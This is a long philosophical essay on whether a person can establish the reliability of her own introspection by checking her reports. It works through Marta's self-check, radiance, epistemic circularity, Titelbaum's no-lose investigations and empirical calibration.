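Even if a feeling gives Marta perfect grounds, she has to put it into words or concepts to report it. Giustina and Kriegel (2017), in *Fact-Introspection, Thing-Introspection, and Inner Awareness*, separate these two stages. They start from Fred Dretske's perceptual distinction between seeing a green tree and seeing that the tree is green. Similarly, a cat without the concept of toast can smell burning toast but cannot smell that the toast is burning.

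Giustina and Kriegel think that people can likewise introspect their hunger without introspecting that they are hungry. People need the concept of hunger to introspect that they are hungry, and they can normally say what they have introspected, but they need no concepts to introspect the hunger itself. For example, someone who smells durian for the first time can attend to the experience and appreciate what it is like before she has a concept for it. She has to apply concepts to describe the experience, and once she does, she is introspecting a fact rather than a thing.

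Giustina and Kriegel use the distinction between introspecting facts and introspecting things to answer Eric Schwitzgebel, who argues that introspection is unreliable partly because careful introspectors disagree. For example, some philosophers say that conscious thought has its own distinctive feel, and others deny it. Giustina and Kriegel reply that such arguments typically show only that people are poor at introspecting facts. They say their theory may even imply that introspecting a thing is infallible, but they only sketch how such introspection might help to justify beliefs.

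The theory relies on a notion of inner awareness, people's awareness of their own conscious states. Silins, in *The Lamp that Illuminates Itself*, holds that every conscious state comes with such awareness, and that people are aware of a state because it is conscious, not the other way round. When someone sits on a wet bench, her feeling of wetness makes her aware of that feeling. He compares this to a lamp that illuminates itself, an image he takes from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti. If a feeling is itself what makes someone aware of it, as Kriegel also thinks, then she can't have that awareness without the feeling, which would explain why there is no room for error.

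But inner awareness supports radiance only indirectly. On Silins's account, Marta is aware of her feeling, which is not the same as being aware *that* she feels cold. The woman who smells durian for the first time is aware of her experience but may have no grounds for believing that it is an experience of durian. So we need a further argument to get from awareness of a feeling to justification for a belief about it.

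Still, the distinction suggests an answer to the complaint that Marta can only compare one introspective report with another. She could introspect the cold itself, without concepts, and compare her report with that. She would then be checking the capacity she wants to test against one that may be infallible. But to judge that the feeling matches her report, she has to recognise it as a feeling of cold, which means applying the concept again. If she is bad at applying it, she is likely to make the same mistake twice.

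### When the state is the evidence

Silins's probabilistic objection to the No Error inference is that Marta's judgement is just what one would expect if she had made an introspective error. If mental states are evidence, this objection no longer applies in every case.

Silins distinguishes two cases. When Marta judges that her flight leaves at 1.20 but doesn't believe it, her judgement is her only introspective evidence that she has the belief, and the objection still works. When she both judges it and believes it, her evidence may include the belief, which would rule out the error. In the figures invented earlier, she judged "1.20" on 50 occasions and had the belief on 49 of them. If the belief counts as evidence, the probability of an error given her evidence on those 49 occasions is zero, not 2 per cent. Silins does not object to this, since he can allow that beliefs are a source of justification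 as long as judgements are too.

The effect on a track record is large. Suppose again that Marta thinks her introspection is equally likely to be perfect or no better than tossing a coin. When she relied on her ten reports alone, her confidence that it was perfect stayed at about 50 per cent. Now her evidence also includes the cold, the headache and the other eight states. If her introspection is perfect, all ten reports were bound to match these states, but if it is no better than tossing a coin, the chance of ten matches was only 1 in 1,024. Her confidence should rise to 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 per cent.

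One might object that Marta can't tell the two cases apart. When she judges that she believes her flight leaves at 1.20, the judgement feels the same to her whether or not she has the belief. A defender would like to reply that in the bad case, where she lacks the belief, she has no introspective justification at all for thinking she has it. Silins examines an argument for this. If Marta does not believe that her flight leaves at 1.20, then she has introspective justification to believe that she doesn't. But nobody can have justification to believe two contradictory claims. So she can't also have introspective justification to believe that she does.

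Silins answers that "justification" changes its meaning halfway through the argument. Someone can have some justification for each of two contradictory claims, as when one neighbour says the shop is open and another says it is shut, but she can't have all-things-considered justification for both. He thinks the absence of a belief could always justify Marta in thinking she lacks it only in the weaker sense, because her therapist might give her stronger evidence that she has it. Smithies could resist this step, because he thinks introspective justification is indefeasible. But then the argument is only as plausible as that claim, which many people will reject because they think a therapist's evidence can outweigh introspection.

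### Good grounds and bad reports

The simple theory has a more serious problem as a defense of Marta's conclusion. According to the theory, people's grounds are infallible, but it doesn't follow that their reports are. In the version of the initiation story that Smithies discusses, a newcomer expects a red-hot poker, feels an ice cube and believes he is in pain. According to Smithies, the newcomer has introspective justification to believe that he feels cold, which he ignores, and none to believe that he is in pain.

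Smithies gives other examples of people who don't use their grounds. A baby in pain lacks the concepts to believe that it is in pain, and an injured footballer may not notice his pain until the match is over. Smithies replies in the same way to Schwitzgebel's claim that introspection is unreliable. He says people are always in a position to know their own mental states, but they can't always use that position, and there may be more hard cases than they realise. This is a good defence of the simple theory, but it means the theory could be true of someone whose reports were mostly false.

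Marta can check her report against her feeling only by using the capacity she is testing. The simple theory therefore allows her argument to succeed, but only if that capacity is already reliable.

A defender might instead claim that the nature of the states guarantees true reports. On the containment account, for example, nobody can make a certain kind of judgement about feeling cold without feeling cold. But then anyone who understands the account can work out that such judgements are true without making any. Ten successes would add nothing for them, just as measuring ten triangles adds nothing for someone who has proved that their angles sum to 180 degrees. If Marta had never heard of the containment account, she might still learn something from her successes, as a child might by measuring triangles. But she would have only introspection to check her judgements with, whereas the child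 can measure the angles with a protractor.

### Alston and Van Cleve on circular arguments

Alston's defence of circular arguments does not need radiance. He illustrates it with perception, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on epistemic circularity explains. The simplest way to argue that perception is reliable is to collect a sample of perceptual beliefs, find out how many are true, and generalise. But people check these beliefs by looking or listening again, which means forming more perceptual beliefs. Alston thinks arguments for the reliability of the other basic sources, including introspection, are circular in the same way.

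He argues that such arguments can still work because a belief is justified if its source is sufficiently reliable, whether or not the believer has any view about the source. If Marta's introspection is in fact reliable, she is justified in believing that she is cold and that she has just said so. If her memory and inductive reasoning are reliable too, her conclusion is also justified. She can rely on introspection throughout because she doesn't have to show that it is reliable before using it.

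Van Cleve defends this kind of view by arguing that the alternative is scepticism. If Marta had to know that a source was reliable before she could learn anything from it, she would face the same regress as in her search for prior support. She has a limited number of sources, so she would eventually have to reuse one.

Some philosophers try to avoid this choice with coherentism, the view that beliefs become justified together by supporting one another. Marta's beliefs about her states and her belief that introspection is reliable could then become justified at the same moment. Van Cleve replies that this is no improvement, because she would go through the same steps and the coherentist would disagree only about when her premises became justified. Reid thought that people know directly that their faculties are reliable, through a further faculty he called common sense. But they would also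 need to know that common sense is reliable, and if they know this through common sense, they have again used a source to establish its own reliability, this time without even collecting a record.

Van Cleve's argument is a strong reason to allow that some sources can justify beliefs before anyone has checked them, but a weaker reason to accept Marta's conclusion. If Silins's view is tenable, for example, there is a third option besides scepticism and easy knowledge, because Marta can have justified beliefs about her own mind without being able to use them to rule out an introspective error.

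### Crystal balls

The standard objection to circular arguments is that they would support bad sources equally well. A fortune-teller could look into her crystal ball, see that it will rain, look again to check, and conclude after ten such successes that crystal balls are reliable. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, adds that if such reasoning were acceptable, beliefs about reliability would be trivial to justify, though they seem to need an independent check.

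Alston has a partial answer. The fortune-teller's argument has the same form as Marta's, but it justifies its conclusion only if its premises are justified, and on his account they aren't, because crystal balls are not reliable. So circular arguments don't support good and bad sources equally. But the fortune-teller could say the same about her own argument, and it would seem as good to her as Marta's does to Marta. Alston admits this. He says that people who ask whether a source is reliable want to tell the trustworthy sources from the others, and that it doesn't help them to learn that a source can be shown to be reliable if it is reliable.

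Sosna explains the gap by distinguishing between satisfying an epistemic principle and discharging it. If Marta's beliefs are reliably formed, she satisfies the principle that reliably formed beliefs are justified. To discharge the principle, she would have to find out that her beliefs are reliably formed, which Alston's defence doesn't require. Sosna argues that defenders of circular arguments face a dilemma. If it is easy to be justified in believing the premises, the arguments either support the reliability of any source or make knowledge of reliability trivial. If the defenders require better evidence for the premises, that evidence will have to include the conclusion, which makes the arguments logically circular.

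Alston tried to fill the gap with a practical argument. He argued that people can't examine anything, including the reliability of their sources, without using some way of forming beliefs. They can't stop forming beliefs, and a new set of practices would be no easier to defend than the ones they already have. So it is reasonable for them to keep the practices that are firmly established in their lives. This distinguishes introspection from crystal-ball gazing, which few people would find hard to give up. But a sceptic can accept that trusting introspection is practical and still deny that anyone has good grounds for thinking it reliable. Alston later abandoned the argument.

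Alston's defenders could reply, as Moore's followers do, that such arguments justify their conclusions but can't resolve doubts about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, since no one, including her, doubts her gauge. They just don't know whether it is reliable. Marta likewise started out neither doubting her introspection nor knowing whether it was reliable.

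Alston's defence also makes it hard to judge Marta's reasoning more favourably than Roxanne's. A gauge is not a basic source, and Roxanne could check hers with a dipstick. But if justification requires only reliability, and her gauge is reliable, then her beliefs about her fuel are justified without the dipstick, and so is her conclusion that the gauge is reliable. A rule that only basic sources may support themselves would separate the two cases, but it isn't clear why basic sources should have this privilege, apart from the fact that people can't do without them.

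### Deception about one's own mind

Both defences connect justification closely with truth. On the simple theory, nobody can have introspective justification for a false belief, and on Alston's theory, nobody can have justification from an unreliable source. In *The Evil Demon Inside*, Silins argues against both connections by describing someone deceived by a demon about his own beliefs.

Suppose Rene judges that Paris is in France. At that moment the demon removes enough of the dispositions that make up his standing belief for him to lose it. Rene asks himself whether he believes that Paris is in France, and answers that he does. The demon then restores the dispositions. It does this nearly every time Rene makes a judgement, and he never notices anything wrong. Silins thinks that it would still be irrational for Rene to judge "Paris is in France, but I don't believe that it is", and takes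 this to show that Rene's judgements still justify him in believing that he has the corresponding beliefs, even though they are nearly always misleading about what he believes at the time.

Smithies has to treat Rene very differently, because on his theory people who lack a belief have introspective justification to believe that they lack it. So each time the demon interferes, Rene has justification to believe that he is judging something he doesn't believe. After enough such cases, he has justification to conclude that his judgements systematically fail to match his beliefs. Silins calls this a kind of introspective bootstrapping. He thinks it absurd that Rene could have even slight justification for that conclusion, since the demon has given him no hint of the deception.

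Smithies can reply that Rene has this justification but can't use it. He holds that a demon can't deceive people about their own mental states without making them irrational, judged by an ideal that real people often miss. But Rene couldn't have discovered the missing beliefs however carefully he thought. If he is irrational, it is in a sense that has little to do with Marta's question of whether she had good reason to trust her reports.

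Rene's case also weakens Alston's answer about crystal balls, which depended on unreliable sources giving no justification. If Rene's judgements justify him despite being unreliable, and circular arguments can succeed, then he could collect ten apparent successes and become justified in believing that his judgements are an excellent guide to his beliefs. Some reliabilists say that a source need be reliable only in normal circumstances, not in a demon's world. This would let them agree that Rene is justified and still reject crystal balls, but it would not stop him from reaching his false conclusion.

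But Silins's argument does not extend easily to feelings. Philosophers usually describe a demon's victim as someone with the same inner life as an ordinary person but false beliefs about the world. Silins accepts that nobody can describe someone deceived about their feelings this way, because two people with the same feelings and the same beliefs about them must be equally right or wrong. Rene's case works because a standing belief consists partly of dispositions that don't show up in consciousness.

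His other example concerns remembered experiences. When people notice a background noise, it can seem to them that they had been hearing it all along. Some researchers think that people hear only what they attend to, and that this is therefore an illusion, like supposing that the light in a fridge is always on because it is on whenever one looks. If they are right, such memories are systematically wrong, but Silins argues that someone who has never heard of the illusion is still justified in trusting them. Marta attends to each of her ten states, so this particular illusion would not affect her record.

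A defender of the simple theory could therefore restrict Marta's argument to her current feelings, leaving out her beliefs. A demon could still make her misclassify every feeling, as the newcomer misclassified the ice cube. According to the simple theory, she would then have conclusive grounds for describing all her feelings correctly, but she would not be using those grounds.

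## Whether the self-check could have exposed an error

Someone who misclassified her feelings in this way would notice nothing wrong when she checked them. Suppose Marta is right 95 per cent of the time when she reports whether she has a certain feeling, while her friend Nadia is right only half the time. They follow the same procedure in the same kitchen. Nadia reports that she is cold when she isn't, then asks herself whether the report matches how she feels. Since she takes herself to be cold, she writes down a success. After an hour both women have ten successes out of ten, although five of Nadia's reports were false.

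Neither of them could expect her notebook to convince a friend who knew how she had filled it in. Melchior argues that, given two principles about internal rationality, it is irrational to be persuaded by any bootstrapping argument.

### What ten agreements are worth

Suppose a woman doesn't know whether she is more like Marta or Nadia, and thinks her reports are equally likely to be 95 per cent or 50 per cent accurate. She first has them checked by an independent method. Assume for simplicity that this method never errs and that her mistakes are independent of one another. An agreement between her report and the method is then 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, times as likely if she is the better introspector, and a disagreement is a tenth as likely. Ten agreements multiply the odds by 1.9 ten times, from even to about 613 to 1 in favour of 95 per cent accuracy.

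If she compares each report with itself, the two are certain to agree, whichever kind of introspector she is. Each success multiplies the odds by 1, so they stay even.

| Result of ten checks | Odds for 95% over 50% accuracy, independent check | The same odds, each report compared with itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10 agreements | 613 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 8 agreements, 2 disagreements | 1.7 to 1 | Cannot happen |
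| 7 agreements, 3 disagreements | 1 to 11 | Cannot happen |
| 5 agreements, 5 disagreements | About 1 to 4,000 | Cannot happen |

Even if the independent method is right only 90 per cent of the time, ten agreements still give odds of about 227 to 1, provided its mistakes are unrelated to hers. But if it makes exactly the mistakes she makes, the agreements give no support at all, however accurate it is. So part of what "independent" means here is that the method's mistakes are unrelated to hers.

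### No Feedback

Jonathan Weisberg's *Bootstrapping in General* (2010) proposes a rule against this way of gaining support, which he calls No Feedback. It concerns arguments in two stages, in which someone infers intermediate conclusions from her premises and then uses them to infer a final conclusion. As *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* states the rule, such an argument fails if three conditions hold:

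1. She inferred the intermediate conclusions from the premises.
2. She inferred the final conclusion from the intermediate ones, possibly together with some of the premises, by an argument that works only if it makes the final conclusion at least *x* probable.
3. The premises do not make the final conclusion at least *x* probable without the help of the intermediate ones.

Someone who has seen 100 black ravens may infer that the next one will be black. But she can't then count that raven as the 101st in her evidence and become more confident about the 102nd. Roxanne does something similar when she infers ten fuel levels from ten gauge readings and then counts those levels as evidence that the gauge is reliable. The readings alone don't make its reliability probable, so adding fuel levels inferred from them can't either.

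Weisberg puts the fault this late in the argument because of drivers like Charlie. Charlie knows that his gauge is reliable, so he meets the demand for prior support. He then trusts a run of readings, much as Charles did with his barometer, and concludes that the gauge is *super*-reliable, though only the gauge supports this.

No Feedback can rule out ordinary reasoning in stages. Suppose a test makes it 95 per cent probable that a patient has an infection, and a drug has a 95 per cent chance of helping if he has it and none if he doesn't. The test result then makes it only about 90 per cent probable that the drug will help. If the doctor's argument needs 95 per cent, No Feedback rules it out, even though each of her two steps reached that figure. This is arguably the right result, since the risks add up, but people often reason in stages without keeping track of them. Douven and Kelp call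 Weisberg's blanket rejection of such reasoning unwarranted, and prefer milder restrictions taken from an older discussion in the philosophy of science.

*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* accepts the rule but objects that it leaves Roxanne justified in believing that her tank is full. The paper argues that even this belief is unjustified, because a method of forming beliefs must have passed tests against the person's other methods. The objection is less of a problem for Weisberg because he is defending evidentialism, the view that justification depends on a person's evidence, and evidentialists need not accept that Roxanne's belief about her tank is justified.

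Whether No Feedback applies to Marta depends on radiance. If she infers from her report that she is cold, her argument has the same structure as Roxanne's and the rule blocks it. But if radiance is true, she doesn't infer that she is cold from anything, so the fact that she is cold counts as one of her premises. She then has ten feelings and ten reports as premises, which together make it probable that her introspection is reliable. The third condition isn't met, so a defender of radiance can accept No Feedback and keep Marta's argument.

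Hilary Kornblith argues that, however the bootstrapper forms her premises, the procedure as a whole is unreliable even if each step is reliable, because it checks whether a device is accurate by looking at it and trusting it. Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, agrees that reliabilists should say this, but thinks it creates a problem for them. The final belief results both from a short process, deduction from reliably formed beliefs, and from the longer process that includes it. If the short process is reliable and the long one isn't, reliabilism implies that the belief is both justified and unjustified. Reliabilists could call the deduction unreliable too, but they would need a natural way of classifying it as unreliable. They would also have to say the same of many harmless-looking deductions, such as the inference that either the device was accurate or it will snow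 tomorrow.

It isn't clear that the whole procedure is unreliable for introspection. Everyone who uses it concludes that she is reliable, so if nine people in ten are reliable introspectors, that conclusion will be true nine times in ten. A doctor who told all his patients that they were healthy might do just as well in a healthy town, but his method is flawed because he would tell the sick ones the same thing.

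### No-lose investigations

Titelbaum generalizes this complaint. He argues that an investigation can't support a claim unless it could also undermine it. He finds earlier versions of this idea in Francis Bacon and later in Karl Popper's view that a theory must be falsifiable to be testable.

In Titelbaum's main example, the King of England has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester, Giacomo, is a ladies' man. He orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, which must be true if the rumour is true and convincingly invented if it is false. The penalty for disobedience is death, so the King knows Giacomo will obey. Giacomo really is a ladies' man, and he tells true stories. Titelbaum thinks it absurd that the King could now be justified in believing the rumour, since the King would have heard much the same if it had been false.

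Titelbaum calls an inquiry of this kind a no-lose investigation. Someone knows that she will investigate a claim between now and a definite later time, and three conditions hold:

1. She is not justified now in believing the claim.
2. She knows now that at the later time she will not be justified in believing that the claim is false.
3. She knows now that if the claim is true, she will be justified at the later time in believing it.

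The conditions concern what the investigator knows beforehand. A driller standing above an oil field is bound to strike oil, but she doesn't know this, so as far as she knows, she could find none. Titelbaum also makes exceptions for people who expect to lose relevant evidence, and for claims whose truth depends on who makes them or when.

Vogel had considered a similar complaint about Roxanne and rejected it. He pointed out that the process by which a person knows that she is conscious can't give any other result, but nobody thinks anything is wrong with it. Titelbaum answers that a person has justification to believe that she is conscious whenever she is conscious, so she never meets the first condition.

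This works for the present moment, but a patient might wonder before an operation whether she will be awake at three o'clock. If she is awake then, she will be able to tell, and if she isn't, she won't be able to conclude that she is unconscious. There is nothing wrong with her finding out that she is awake in this way. Titelbaum could answer that his principle covers only people who know they will keep the relevant justification they already have, which is doubtful for someone under anaesthetic. He uses this restriction to exclude Luke Skywalker, who will learn whether there is still good in his father only if his father doesn't kill him. The exception doesn't apply to Marta, because she will be awake and have all her evidence whether or not her reports are true.

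To apply the conditions to Marta, we have to change her conclusion slightly. Someone who is right 95 per cent of the time has only a 60 per cent chance of making ten true reports, so Marta can't be sure in advance that her record will be good if she is merely reliable. Suppose instead that she is investigating whether her introspection of clear sensations is perfect. She starts with no justification for believing this, so the first condition holds. If it is true, all ten reports will be true, and if she knows this and accepts the five premises of her original argument, she also knows that she will become justified in believing it. The second condition depends on what happens when a report is false.

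### What a missing feeling can justify

Radiance, as Marta's argument uses it, implies nothing about what she is justified in believing when she isn't cold. If only the presence of a feeling can give her grounds for belief, then when she falsely reports a headache, she has no headache to support the report but also no grounds for believing it is false.

Suppose she is about to make a single report, again thinks 95 and 50 per cent accuracy equally likely, and learns nothing about her accuracy from *which* report she makes. There is a 72.5 per cent chance that the report will be true. If it is, the feeling and the report together raise her confidence in the higher figure from 50 to about 66 per cent. If it is false, she gets no evidence of that, so her confidence stays at 50. On average, she will end up at about 61 per cent. But if she can foresee that making one report will raise her confidence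 by an average of 11 points, it is hard to see why she should wait for the report before becoming more confident.

One-sided radiance doesn't always have this result, because a person who lacks one feeling may have another that excludes it. If Marta reports feeling cold when she feels hot, feeling hot justifies her in believing that she does, and she can tell that this rules out feeling cold. But many feelings aren't excluded by any other. An ice cube may make the newcomer at the initiation feel cold, but feeling cold doesn't rule out being in pain.

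A defender could instead adopt two-sided radiance, which adds that when Marta isn't cold, this fact justifies her in believing that she isn't. In the calculation above, a false report would then lower her confidence in the higher figure to about 9 per cent. Her expected confidence would be exactly the 50 per cent she started with, so she could no longer expect to raise it simply by making a report.

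Titelbaum proves a more general result with a principle he calls Negative Self-Intimation: if a person isn't justified in believing something, she is justified in believing that she isn't. Suppose Marta finished her hour without being justified in believing that her introspection is perfect. By this principle, she would be justified in believing that she wasn't. She knows that she would have been if her introspection were perfect, so by closure she would be justified in believing that her introspection is *not* perfect. But in a no-lose investigation she can't end up justified in believing that. So she must finish justified in believing that her introspection is perfect.

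She could work all this out before she started. Titelbaum also assumes that if she is now justified in believing she will later be justified in believing something, she is already justified in believing it. So she would have been justified from the beginning, which contradicts the first condition. If Negative Self-Intimation and the other assumptions are true, no-lose investigations are impossible.

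Two-sided radiance, which concerns missing feelings, is closely related to Negative Self-Intimation, which concerns missing justification. Titelbaum connects them in a note on dogmatism, James Pryor's view that if someone seems to see a hand, her experience justifies her in believing that there is a hand, even without prior support. Titelbaum suggests that if she does *not* seem to see a hand, she is justified in believing that she doesn't seem to see one. If she knows the theory, she can then tell that she hasn't received this kind of justification.

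It is harder to see how an absence could be a ground, because a missing headache gives Marta nothing to attend to. Still, people usually know when they don't have a headache, and if they need no further evidence when they have one, it would be odd for them to need some when they don't.

For beliefs, the two-sided view gives Rene grounds to conclude that his judgements fail to match his beliefs, a consequence Silins found absurd. But without some such grounds, a person whose judgements did match her beliefs could run a no-lose investigation. Unless they give up another premise, defenders of radiance for beliefs therefore have to accept either that Rene has this hidden evidence or that Marta can succeed this easily.

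Titelbaum allows other responses. One is scepticism about all justification. Another is Wright's view, on which Marta was entitled from the start to accept that her introspection is reliable, so the first condition never holds. The last is to deny closure, perhaps by making justification relative to a set of alternatives. Marta might be justified in believing that she is cold when the alternatives are that she feels warm or hot, but not when they include the possibility that she misjudged the feeling. *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems* (Bradley 2014) also uses relevant alternatives to answer the bootstrapping problem. Titelbaum suspects, but doesn't claim to have proved, that these and Negative Self-Intimation are the only options.

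### Changing one's mind

Given two-sided radiance, Titelbaum's conditions don't rule out Marta's procedure, because those conditions concern propositional justification. When Nadia wrongly reports that she is cold, she has good grounds for believing that she isn't, and so for believing that her report is false. The definition doesn't depend on whether she uses those grounds.

To use them, she would have to judge that she isn't cold, which she could hardly do while sincerely maintaining that she is. Normally, she would change her mind. If she then compared her new judgement with her feeling, she would find another match and record another success. A procedure that always tests her latest opinion will never record an error, even if she often corrects herself.

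She can improve the check by writing down each report and not altering it. Suppose she writes at ten past three that she feels cold, and a minute later judges that she doesn't feel cold and didn't a minute ago. She has some reason to count the first report as a mistake. But she might have been right the first time, and wrongly changing her mind would seem to her just like correcting a mistake. If her feeling didn't change, she can be sure that one of the two judgements was false, but not which one.

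So changing her mind can count as detecting an error if she keeps the old report and has reason to think the feeling didn't change. But many people who misjudge a feeling will never have second thoughts. Suppose Nadia knows that once she has made a report she always sticks to it. She then knows before she sits down that she will finish the hour believing she got ten out of ten, whatever her unused grounds support. Titelbaum's conditions don't cover this case if two-sided radiance is true, but his reason for objecting to the King's evening with Giacomo seems to apply to it just as well.

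### Asking the same question twice

Marta could look for such conflicts on purpose. Suppose she has reason to think that she'll either have a headache for the next ten minutes or not have one at all in that time, and she asks herself once a minute whether her head hurts. If she answers yes seven times and no three times, at least three of her answers are false. She can discover this without knowing which answer is right. The majority could still be wrong, so her accuracy could be either 70 or 30 per cent.

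She needs a reason other than her answers to think that the headache is stable. Otherwise, she could explain every conflict by saying that the pain came and went. Comparisons avoid part of this difficulty. Suppose she judges that, at a single moment, her headache is worse than her toothache, her toothache is worse than her backache, and her backache is worse than her headache. At least one of these judgements must be false.

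Matching answers are harder to interpret. If her mistakes are independent, someone who is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row, while someone who is right half the time has a 1 in 512 chance. Ten matching answers are therefore about 307 times as likely from the first person as from the second, which is good evidence that she isn't guessing. But they can't show whether she is a very good introspector or a very bad one, because someone who was right only 5 per cent of the time would give ten matching answers exactly as often as someone who was right 95 per cent of the time.

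Mistakes about feelings also needn't be independent. Nadia may consistently mistake tension in her neck for a headache, and so give the same wrong answer every time. Ten matching answers are *more* likely if she does this than if she makes occasional random slips, by a ratio of about 5 to 3. A person may also repeat an answer simply because she remembers giving it a minute earlier.

A consistency test can go badly, so it is not a no-lose investigation. But avoiding Titelbaum's conditions isn't enough to make a test a good one. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* makes a similar point about a fortune-teller who uses his crystal ball to check whether crystal balls are reliable. Titelbaum's principle doesn't rule this out, because the fortune-teller might have seen that they aren't reliable. But if he sees that they are, he is hardly entitled to believe it.

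The same paper compares testing a person's methods against one another to people synchronizing their watches before a task that depends on timing. The watches may agree to the second even if nobody checked a standard clock. If one later differs from the rest, at least one watch is wrong, but if they all agree, they could still all be ten minutes slow.

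## Whether empirical evidence can supply the missing support

To check someone's introspection, we would need another measure of what she feels, and a reason to trust that measure that doesn't depend on other people's introspective reports. Philosophers call the general task the problem of calibration. *Calibrating Introspection* (Spener 2015) takes its statement of the problem from Alvin Goldman, who asks in what conditions introspection works well and about which mental states it is accurate. Both questions apply to any instrument. A kitchen scale, for example, may be accurate only on a level surface and only up to five kilos.

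### A headband for headaches

Suppose a laboratory lends Marta a headband designed to light up when its wearer has a headache. She reports once an hour whether her head hurts, and the light agrees with her all day. Unlike the dipstick that Roxanne never used, the headband may depend on the method it is supposed to check, which here is introspection. Its makers had to find out which signals from the muscles or the brain go with headaches, and the obvious way was to ask volunteers whether their heads hurt and keep the signal that best matched the answers. If they did that and the volunteers were wrong, the headband is wrong too.

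The headband would still be of some use. It was built from other people's reports, so if Marta guesses half the time, as Nadia does, the light will often contradict her. With a thousand volunteers, careless slips will also tend to cancel out. But if most of the volunteers mistook neck tension for a headache, the headband will detect neck tension, and Marta will agree with it if she makes the same mistake. The headband could show that she is as good as other people at reporting headaches, but not that people in general are good at it.

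The makers could also use evidence other than reports. Blows to the head usually hurt, aspirin usually helps, and people in pain tend to wince. If the headband's signal rose after a blow and fell after an aspirin, that would be some evidence that it measures pain, even if the makers had never asked anyone how they felt. They would still be relying on introspection, since they know partly from bumping their own heads that blows hurt, but only about obvious pains. They could then use the headband to test reports of faint ones.

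Uriah Kriegel's article *Introspection, Seriously* gives his impression that 80 per cent of the work in areas of consciousness research such as vision science consists of devising objective measures that confirm what the scientists already know from introspection. If scientists choose a measure because it agrees with introspection, that agreement is weak evidence that introspection is accurate. But one reader replied that vision scientists are often surprised by their findings, such as people's failure to notice large changes in a scene. Measures that can produce such surprises are more independent of introspection than Kriegel's description suggests.

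Kriegel claims only that introspection is minimally reliable, meaning that a person is more likely to be in a state when she judges by introspection that she is in it than when she judges that she isn't. This is a low standard. Suppose Marta is bored on 30 per cent of the occasions when she reports boredom and on 10 per cent of the occasions when she reports not being bored. She meets Kriegel's standard, although seven in ten of her reports of boredom are false.

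He compares introspection with his sense of smell, which is also weak but useful. If he smells coffee, he can look for the pot, but he thinks introspection is people's only access to consciousness. He accepts that people should trust introspection more where it is more reliable, but says this requires an "independent hold" on how reliable it is in each area, which they may not have when they start.

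### Binoculars and pizza

Spener thinks that people already have a way to judge whether introspection is reliable, because they use it to do things and can see whether they succeed. She starts with eyesight, where we explain a woman's ability to find her way home partly by supposing that she sees the streets correctly. The woman might get home once by luck while hallucinating, but not regularly. The same kind of explanation applies to an ability that isn't being used. A woman sitting in a garden chair is able to shoo her cat away partly because she can see it, even if she leaves it alone.

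Some abilities seem to depend on introspection. A birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by judging whether things look fuzzy. A customer decides between a large and a small pizza by judging how hungry he feels. Someone with an hour to run several errands notices that her thoughts are racing and slows down so that she can plan properly. Spener proposes that it is rational to regard introspective judgements as knowledge when doing so helps to explain why people have such abilities.

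She compares introspection with a voice that tells someone every morning whether their bus will be late. If the voice is right for months, that person will reasonably trust it even when the radio disagrees. On this view, people are confident in introspection because they have long experience of acting on it. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) suspects instead that they are confident because nobody ever corrects them.

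Whether the proposal escapes the circle depends on how people find out they have succeeded. The person who hears the voice can see when the bus arrives. If Marta orders a large pizza and leaves half of it, everyone at the table can see that she ordered too much. If she finishes it and still feels a little hungry, she finds that out by introspection, unless she then orders something else, which the others can see. The birdwatcher can name the bird and ask a companion whether she is right. In each case at least part of the result is public, and the person could have failed.

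But success may show only that Marta's hunger guides her choices, not that her judgements about it do. A dog that stops eating when it is full presumably doesn't judge that it is full. The birdwatcher may turn the wheel until she can see the bird's feathers, without thinking about how things look to her. In *Introspective Insecurity*, Bayne finds Spener's argument plausible but agrees with Schwitzgebel that it is an open question how many everyday abilities rely on introspection. Spener accepts that people often order from habit, but she needs only some cases in which an introspective judgement is part of the best explanation.

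One could look for such cases by separating the judgement from the hunger. Suppose Marta writes down whether she is very hungry, moderately hungry or not very hungry. A friend who can't see her then uses only the note to order her a large, medium or small pizza, so her hunger can't guide his choice directly. She eats at irregular times and has no clock, so she can't judge her hunger by the time. Eight right choices in ten would be about 99 times as likely if her notes let him choose the right size 80 per cent of the time as they would be if he were guessing. Five right choices in ten would be about 5 times as likely if he were guessing.

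This test of everyday success would support only rough judgements, because it can reveal only mistakes that affect what people do. Spener points out that people are good at ordering about the right amount of food, but not exactly the right amount. Their success therefore supports the view that they can tell whether they are very hungry or not, but not that they can make finer distinctions. Similarly, if the same tablet relieves headaches and neck tension, Marta could confuse the two sensations for years without any ill effect.

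Spener uses this limit to answer Goldman's question about which states introspection reports accurately. She thinks the everyday evidence supports judgements such as "I have a headache" and "I'm not seeing things clearly". It doesn't support answers to theoretical questions, such as how much of the visual field is sharp, because people can focus binoculars without knowing those answers. To answer his question about the conditions under which introspection is accurate, one can look for what successful cases have in common, such as the person being alert, undistracted and sober.

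People can also be wrong about their own abilities. Spener mentions research showing that people misjudge how accurate eyewitnesses are and how fairly they assess male and female job applicants. She welcomes such corrections because they mean scientists can improve on everyday feedback. All this feedback depends on perception and memory, so it won't satisfy anyone who demands prior support for every source. But Marta's difficulty was that she could check her introspection only with more introspection, and evidence such as a half-eaten pizza doesn't come from introspection.

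### Reports of reasons and past choices

Psychologists can check a report most easily when it concerns something they can observe. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed evidence that people are sometimes unaware of what has influenced them. In one of their own experiments, people choosing among identical stockings picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the experimenters asked whether position had affected their choice, nearly all said no. The experimenters found this effect by counting choices, so they didn't have to trust anyone's introspection.

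This method shows that position influenced some participants, but not which ones, so some of those who denied it may have been right. The experiment also tests only reports of causes. Someone who was wrong about why she preferred a pair could still be right that she preferred it. Even Schwitzgebel, a critic of introspection, says that not knowing why you chose a pair of socks is quite different from being unable to tell how your back feels now.

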